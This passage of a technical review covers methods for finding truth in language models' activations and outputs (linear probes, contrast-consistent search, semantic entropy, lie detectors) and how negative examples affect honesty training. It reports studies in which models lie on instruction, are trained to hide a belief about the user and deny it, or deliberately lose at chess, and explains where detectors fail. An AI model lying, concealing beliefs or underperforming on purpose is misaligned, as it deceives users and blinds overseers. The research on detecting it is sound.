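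Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used these directions by changing its activations while it judged a translation. The prompt gave two statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a new statement for the model to judge. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", then added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model judged false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if the difference averaged −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, and adding the direction raised the average for false statements to 0.25, the effect would be 0.85.

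| Text used to train the probe | Method | Effect in the 13B model | Effect in the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
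| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The difference of means gave larger effects throughout, as we would expect from the example with Paris and otters. But the probe trained on likely text had almost as large an effect as the best truth probes, even though it classified truth poorly. In the 13B model, the number probe classified translations very well but hardly changed the model's judgements.

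The likelihood direction may have had a strong effect because Marks and Tegmark changed the activations only for ordinary translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would be more informative, because the likelihood direction should then make the model's judgements less accurate. The prompt also asked the model to judge truth, so these effects don't show that it uses the same direction when it writes ordinary text.

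### False statements, mistakes and lies

Researchers often call truth probes "lie detectors", but a false statement isn't always a lie or even the model's own mistake.

| Situation | False statement? | Model's mistake? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes that Sydney is Australia's capital. | Yes | No | No |
| A model has learned this myth and repeats it. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model names Canberra when asked neutrally but Sydney when told to deceive. | Yes | No | Yes |
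| Asked for the capital, a model replies that Sydney is the largest city, to mislead the user. | No | No | No |

Detecting false statements, mistakes and lies requires different labels. Labelling false statements only requires knowing the facts, while labelling mistakes requires checking the model's own answers. Labelling lies also requires evidence of what the model believes, such as the neutral answers that Ren and colleagues collect. They report that larger models give more consistent neutral answers, which makes it more reasonable to treat these answers as beliefs.

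A probe that perfectly followed the facts would flag both the repeated myth and the lie, while one that perfectly followed the model's beliefs would flag only the lie, as a lie detector should. Neither would catch the misleading answer about the largest city, because it contains nothing false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models reliably deceive in this way.

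### Probes for a model's own mistakes

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. It used four models from the Mistral and Llama families and ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. Since the models wrote freely, the answer could come anywhere in the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the useful activations are at "Hartford".

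On trivia questions, a probe reading the activations there scored 0.85 for one Mistral model, compared with 0.71 for a probe reading the last token and 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks, however. Most scored above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't trained on, but Orgad and colleagues found that they rarely did better than a method that needs no training and uses only the model's raw output scores for the tokens in the answer. This was true even though the test counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones. The scores above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of a general truth direction.

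Transfer did work between tasks that need similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall. This fits with Marks and Tegmark's results, because their datasets contained only short, clear statements of fact. A direction that works across many such datasets may still fail on a task where correctness means something other than factual truth, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

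Probes were also worse at recognizing a model's consistent mistakes than its guesses. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes scored 0.84–0.90 at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 at identifying those on which it kept giving the same wrong one. Probes for mistakes may therefore partly detect the model's uncertainty. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a model's internal states could look much the same when it confidently recalls a myth as when it recalls a fact.

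### Tests on lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe detected at least 96% of a model's prompted lies while flagging only 1% of honest replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73% of the lies.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on several kinds of lie, from models told to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes and a method based on follow-up questions did little better than guessing in many of its settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the benchmark. In that paper's main test, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers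 correctly.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, used lies that models told in 12 settings. For example, some models had to protect a client's reputation, and others faced deletion if they played chess too well. The researchers labelled lies by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. When they had GPT-5 review the labels, about 25% changed.

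Researchers have trained whole Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. On the kinds of lie included in training, the chance of ranking a lie above an honest reply rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training set didn't help. Training on one type of feigned inability transferred to losing at chess on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. So poor transfer affects large models as well as small, linear classifiers, and labelled lies can teach a large model to recognize the situations they came from rather than lying in general.

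Some of the labels may also depend on information that the model doesn't have. In one setting, a star next to an option led models to choose a wrong answer. They then gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues counted this as a lie, but the part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the cause of the choice. If so, more labels wouldn't help.

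Larger models did better without special training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 when simply asked about lies in transcripts. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, that had been told to lie about trivia they knew. All four worked better on more capable models.

They then trained models to hide something. One acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. A model trained this way might only have learned to recite the denial, which wouldn't be lying. The researchers therefore kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief, and checked whether it acted on the belief in new tasks, such as choosing feminine word forms in a French translation. The table compares the detectors on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest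 replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | Ranking score, prompted | Ranking score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

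The probe on the reply still ranked a trained lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, so part of its failure came from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and it evidently didn't suit the new replies. A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

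Training wasn't the only cause of the decline. When the researchers prompted a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, instead of training it to, the probe on the reply still did little better than guessing. That probe apparently failed to transfer from lies about facts to lies about the model itself. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its decline probably came from the training.

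A probe can also succeed by detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie. If every false answer follows a deceptive prompt and every true one follows an honest prompt, a probe that detects either would get the same scores. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing correct and incorrect answers under the same prompt. The prompt told the model to play someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models, and many of the probes failed. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that role-play barely changed their probes' scores for false claims, so the result may depend on the probe and the character. Von Klinski and colleagues, including Bürger, who helped develop the two-direction account, call current probes far from reliable.

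### Separating truth from common opinion

Most statements in these datasets don't help show what a probe tracks, because the rival explanations predict the same result for them. The following statements are more informative.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | Yes | No |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. | Yes | No | No |
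| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | No | Yes | Yes |

The first statement doesn't separate truth from likelihood or common opinion. The second separates truth from likelihood, and negated statements like it are the best evidence that probes detect more than likelihood. Only the last two separate truth from common opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't do this. "The Earth is flat" can't either, since most people know it is false.

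A probe can be highly accurate by tracking common opinion rather than truth. If common opinion is right about 980 of 1,000 test statements, a probe that tracks only opinion will score 98% and get the other 20 wrong. Only those 20 can show whether a probe tracks truth or opinion. The training set needs such statements too, because otherwise the labels fit opinion as well as they fit truth, as in Wen and colleagues' prompts.

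Even the right test statements can give results that are hard to interpret. If a probe classifies the claim about the Great Wall as true, it may be tracking opinion or correctly detecting that the model has learned the myth. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by using only myths that the model labels false when prompted neutrally. If the probe still scores those as true, it is probably tracking opinion or likelihood.

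Levinstein and Herrmann point to a limit that better test sets can't remove. People can label a statement only if they can find out whether it is true, so a probe could always have learned "true and verifiable" or "accepted by scientists" instead of "true". These properties differ on statements that nobody can yet check, which is where a probe would be most useful. One response is to look for truth in the activations without using truth labels.

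## Finding truth in a model without truth labels

A truth probe could be fitted without labels if truth had some property that other features lack. One candidate comes from logic, where exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses this property to fit a probe without truth labels.

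### Contrast-consistent search

1. Write a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?"
2. Answer each question both ways to make a contrast pair: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
3. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
4. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
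5. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the version is true.

Let $p^+$ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ its output for the "No" version. Training looks for weights that minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero.

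| Pair | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, answers "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consistent, answers "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without step 4, a probe could reach a loss of zero by detecting the word "Yes". It would output 1 for every "Yes" version and 0 for every "No" version, whatever the question.

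Half of the statements given to the probe are false, but nobody labels which ones, so they are not negative examples. The researchers do supply the information that exactly one statement in each pair is true, as in Li and colleagues' model of learning from pairs.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Swapping the two outputs for every question reverses all the answers but leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, but choosing it requires labels. They also suggested a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is then the false one, provided the model can evaluate such combinations.

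Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. For GPT-J, a base model, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%, so CCS beat the 50% expected from guessing by less than half as much as the probe did. Several of the datasets involved classifying the topic of a text or the sentiment of a review, so "true" often just meant "correctly classified".

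Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the format rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

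### Other features that satisfy the same constraints

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention cats. If the probe outputs $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions that do, and the reverse for questions that don't, both terms of the loss are zero for every pair, yet the probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

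A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. We can take any probe, choose any set of questions, and replace both outputs for those questions by one minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe's answers to those questions reverse, but the loss doesn't change. (The original loss slightly favours low outputs, so Farquhar and colleagues first corrected it to treat 0 and 1 alike.)

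The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. If some prompts contain the word "Banana" and others "Shed", a direction that depends only on that word gives both versions of a question the same score, which violates the first constraint. The probe needs a direction that combines the word with the answer, such as one that is high when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed".

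Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that models can have such directions. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, each film review twice, once labelled "positive" and once "negative", and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

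In a more realistic test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. CCS then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. A third experiment avoided this problem because Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. Instead, the prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for those texts, although two simpler methods without labels remained accurate. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout.

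Burns had already suggested a reply in 2022: a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

A long list of candidates needn't require many labels, though. If each labelled statement rules out half of the remaining candidates, four labels are enough for 16 candidates and ten for about 1,000. It is harder to find statements of known truth value that separate the most similar candidates, such as "true" and "accepted by scientists". On this view, CCS reduces the need for labels without eliminating it.

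### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To test whether a probe follows truth or a model's answers, researchers need a model that has the right information but doesn't always use it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. For example, an addition counted as correct for Bob if the first digit of the result was one too high. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight pretrained models and 12 datasets.

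They fitted probes on easy questions that named Alice and tested them on hard questions that named Bob. In the training questions, the labels matched both the truth and the model's answers, so a probe could have learned either, and only the questions that named Bob could show which it had learned.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often each probe ranked a correct statement above an incorrect one. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, while one trained and tested with correct labels on Alice's questions scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method recovered, so a score of 0.70 would count as 50%.

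| Method | Truth labels in training | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% |
| Difference of means | Yes | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68% |
| CCS | Only to decide which end means "true" | 54% |
| CCS fitted on all questions, including Bob's | Only to decide which end means "true" | 15% |

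All of these probes read an early or middle layer. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's answers instead of the truth. When the questions for Bob were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

The advantage of CCS should be that it can learn from questions nobody can label, but adding those questions made it perform much worse. However, CCS probes that worked well on Alice's questions nearly always worked on Bob's too, which was less true of probes trained on labels.

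Another approach is to learn what a model's activations look like when it answers truthfully, then flag anything unusual. For each of Alice's easy questions, Mallen and colleagues collected a probe's scores at every layer into a list $x$. They then measured how far the list for a new question was from the average list $\mu$:

$$d=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the scores vary and how closely they move together. Suppose there are only two layers, each with scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If a statement scores 1 at both layers, the distance is about 1.0. If it scores 1 at one layer and −1 at the other, the distance is about 4.5, although neither score is unusual by itself. A large distance could therefore indicate that a model's middle layers represent one answer while its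 later layers prepare another.

The best versions of this detector ranked a hard question for Bob as more unusual than a hard question for Alice 95% of the time. The detector was built without any untruthful answers, but most versions used probes trained on statements labelled true or false. The CCS version, which ranked the questions correctly 90% of the time, could work without those labels because reversing a probe's direction doesn't change the distance. Its developer would still need to know that the model had answered the reference questions truthfully.

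An unusual pattern isn't always a falsehood, and the detector might have responded only to Bob's name. But it did worst on the three datasets where the models behaved most similarly for Alice and Bob, which suggests that it also responded to the answers.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Some methods use only what a model writes. A model guessing a stranger's birthday will probably give a different date each time, which is why Kalai and colleagues' safeguard compared two answers to the same question. But answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing, like "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

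*HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's birthday | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| A half-remembered date | One date seven times, another three times | 0.61 |
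| The capital of Australia | Canberra every time | 0 |
| Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes every time | 0 |

The calculation needs no truth labels, but it measures uncertainty rather than truth, and the model in the last row is confidently wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues say the method detects only "confabulations", meaning arbitrary wrong answers. Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that recur however someone phrases the question.

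Confident errors are common enough to matter. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 at separating right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, while probes scored 0.77–0.92 and guessing would score 0.5. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave an identical answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test.

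Errors within a long answer can also support one another. For example, once a model has invented a university for someone, it can be less uncertain about what the person studied there. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive unsupported claims written by four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for later claims in a run than for the first, and later claims outnumbered first claims by almost four to one.

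Sampling many answers also takes a lot of compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations. The training labels come from the model's own samples, so no one needs to know the correct answers. On Llama 2 7B, these probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained on whether answers were correct, though less well than methods that use ten times as much compute. But a probe that accurately predicts semantic entropy will miss the same confident errors that semantic entropy misses.

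### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole set of statements. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the assignment of "True" and "False" labels with the highest score:

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all the other labelled statements})-I$$

$P$ is the probability a base model assigns to label $y_i$ for statement $x_i$ when the prompt shows the other statements and their labels. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

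If each of four labels has a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the logarithms add up to −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each has a probability of 0.5, they add up to −2.77. Labelling everything "True" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search typically starts by giving eight statements random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

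The researchers then fine-tuned base Llama 3 models on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on correct labels.

| Task | CCS | Label search | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The base models often did no better than guessing when asked directly, but they already contained most of the information needed to reject common misconceptions. A developer could extract it without labelling any falsehoods.

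This doesn't show that the model learned to reject myths without negative examples, since web text labels some of them as false. Pretraining also teaches a model how people use the words "True" and "False", so the label search avoids CCS's problem of deciding which end means "true". Wen, Ankner and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training text included the test questions.

The search fails when nothing leads the model to connect the labels with the intended concept. In one test, the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. The prompt didn't reveal this rule, and the method did no better than guessing.

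Wen, Ankner and colleagues present the method as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection, because it requires a feature to make all the labels predictable from one another as well as satisfy simple logic. This requirement excludes "Banana" and "Shed", since nothing in the model's concept of truth depends on those words, but it doesn't exclude common opinion, which a model may be able to predict just as well as truth.

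In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) help explain why the method works. They define coherence as the log probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, where each answer can affect the next. They argue that the supervision comes from pretraining, and that success depends on how closely the pretrained model approximates the process that generates the correct answers. If the model gives a higher probability to a set of answers that includes a myth than to one without it, searching for the most coherent set will favour the myth.

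### When other features stand out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS and several related methods on harder data. It replaced the full label search with a version that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its previous labels. Earlier work had found that the two versions produced labels of similar accuracy.

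In one test, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, along with a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points when punctuation was added to one solution, and by less than 2 when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement stands out more in the model's activations than punctuation or tense does.

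Another test was to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except some combinations of many probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Training a probe on labelled examples from an easy subject, comparisons of numbers, didn't prevent this.

Real collections of statements may also contain few falsehoods. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS did much worse than when half were incorrect. We would expect this from step 4 of the method, which subtracts the averages. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. CCS therefore seems to need falsehoods in its data, even though it doesn't need labels on them. By the same reasoning, CCS should also fail when every claim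 is incorrect, but it did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

The methods were also too confident about statements with no factual answer. When the data mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, the scores for the value judgements were often about as extreme as those for the maths.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and adding labelled easy examples, but neither fix worked reliably. They could see the failures only because they had the correct labels. A developer who used these methods on questions that nobody can answer would get confident labels whether the methods worked or failed.

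### A misconception with no contradictions

Suppose one model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, that parliament meets there and that foreign ambassadors live there. Another has learned the same things about Sydney. The table compares how they might do on the tests above.

| Test | Canberra model | Sydney model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that its city is the capital | 0.95 | 0.95 |
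| Probability that its city is not the capital | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CCS loss | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Canberra every time | Sydney every time |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of each label given the others | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |

Each test compares parts of a model's output or activations with other parts, and these relationships are the same in the Sydney model and the Canberra model. The conjunction test can't tell them apart, because both models will reject "Sydney is the capital and Canberra is the capital". An anomaly detector won't flag the Sydney model's answer, because the model is answering in the same way as when it is right. Krestnikov's coherent false rules caused a similar problem in training.

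Asking more questions helps only if some of the model's other beliefs conflict with the misconception. If the Sydney model also places parliament in Canberra, a search for contradictions could find the conflict, but it would still need a way to choose which belief to reject. If all the model's beliefs are consistent with Sydney being the capital, someone has to check a fact outside the model, such as the address of Parliament House.

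## Honesty training with and without examples of falsehood

A developer can use the result of a fact-check to train a model in several ways. Here are the main ones, using a question about the capital of Australia as an example.

| Training signal | What the developer supplies | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Canberra" | Makes this answer more likely |
| Preference pair | "Canberra" is better than "Sydney" | Makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one |
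| Penalty | "Sydney" is wrong | Makes this answer less likely |
| Right-or-wrong reward | A verdict on each answer the model gives | Makes right answers more likely and all other replies less likely |
| Reward with abstention | The same verdicts, plus a separate score for "I don't know" | Also makes "I don't know" more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong |

Of the training signals discussed here, only demonstrations need no negative examples. A preference pair only ranks one answer above another, and both could be false, but it includes a negative example if the developer pairs a true answer with a false one.

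### What the losses do to false answers

Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning. It uses the same loss as pretraining, applied only to the answer. If $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the question and $y$ the demonstrated answer, then

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

For preference pairs, developers used to train a separate model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss, known as DPO. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and let $g(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measure how much training has raised the log probability of answer $y$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

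$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A developer may want the model to learn about it, but not to state it as fact half the time.

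Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question a probability of 0.5 and two false answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. It calculates these probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each answer's score and rescaling the results to sum to one.

A demonstration of the truth raises the true answer's score by the step size times $(1-0.5)$ and lowers each false answer's score by the step size times its own probability. A penalty on the first false answer lowers its score by the step size times $(1-0.3)$ and raises each other answer's score by the step size times its own probability. The first DPO step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.3 and $\beta=1$, the probabilities change as follows.

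| Training step | True answer | First false answer | Second false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Demonstration of the truth | 0.557 | 0.263 | 0.181 |
| Penalty on the first false answer | 0.560 | 0.235 | 0.205 |
| DPO, truth over the first false answer | 0.559 | 0.248 | 0.192 |

The demonstration lowers the probability of both false answers, even though it mentions neither. Demonstrations therefore implicitly train the model against false answers, but, as in pretraining, they also train it against other true answers. The developer also has to know the truth to write a demonstration.

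To apply a penalty, a trainer only needs to know that a particular answer is wrong. The penalty can target a mistake the model actually makes, and it lowers the probability of that mistake more than a demonstration does. But it doesn't specify which answer should become more likely instead, and here some of the probability moves to the second false answer.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same pattern for penalties in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, and point out that penalising one answer raises the other answers' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. This helps when the model already favours the truth, but it can backfire when the model favours a myth. For example, if the truth has a probability of 0.1, a myth 0.6 and a third answer 0.3, the same penalty on the third answer raises the myth to 0.675 and lowers the truth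 to 0.097.

### When training lowers the preferred answer

Training can move each answer's score separately in the example above, but similar answers in a real model share internal representations, so lowering the rejected answer's score can also lower the preferred answer's. The DPO loss still improves as long as the rejected answer's score falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

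Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. In experiments with single prompts and one-word answers, OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This can be harmless when the probability moves to words with the same meaning. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes".

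In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because many of the training pairs contained two similar refusals. Leaving out the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the part of the update that makes rejected answers less likely, so the problem comes specifically from using explicit negatives.

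### Near-misses

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured how much a model learns from wrong answers by fine-tuning one version of Mistral-7B, a base model, on correct answers to school science questions and another on incorrect answers. They then scored each option in a new multiple-choice question by its log probability under the first version minus its log probability under the second. This score favors options that became likely after training on correct answers but not after training on incorrect ones.

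The base model got 60% of the test questions right. Training it on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and subtracting a version trained on wrong answers from the resulting model raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came when the number of wrong answers went from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The correct answers were hardly necessary, since using the untouched base model in place of the one trained on them gave similar results.

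Wrong answers helped most when they came from the same question as the correct answer. For example, one question asked which substance is a compound, with "table salt" as the correct answer and "salt water" as a wrong one. Answers to other science questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements", helped less. Even phrases from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to about 70%.

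Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the base model must already contain the knowledge. This is convincing, but some of the gain may not come from learning about falsehood. "Is playing the piano" contains no information about compounds. Subtracting the second version's score probably also cancels the effects of wording and word frequency, as Srey and colleagues' contrast method does without any training. The wrong options may also share features unrelated to truth, such as how test writers phrase them. The method only chooses between given options, so it doesn't directly show that a model would write fewer falsehoods.

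Near-misses are harder to use in preference pairs because pairs of similar answers tend to cause likelihood displacement. Hamdan and Yuret avoided this by training two separate versions. The best negative example is probably a wrong answer that is plausible to the model but has a clearly different internal representation from the right one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce plausible but wrong reasoning as negative examples, so people don't have to write them.

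### Training with penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues tested penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times per round, and a program checked the final answers. One copy of the model learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its incorrect ones. They compared these copies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both kinds of attempts.

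| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards for correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties for incorrect attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

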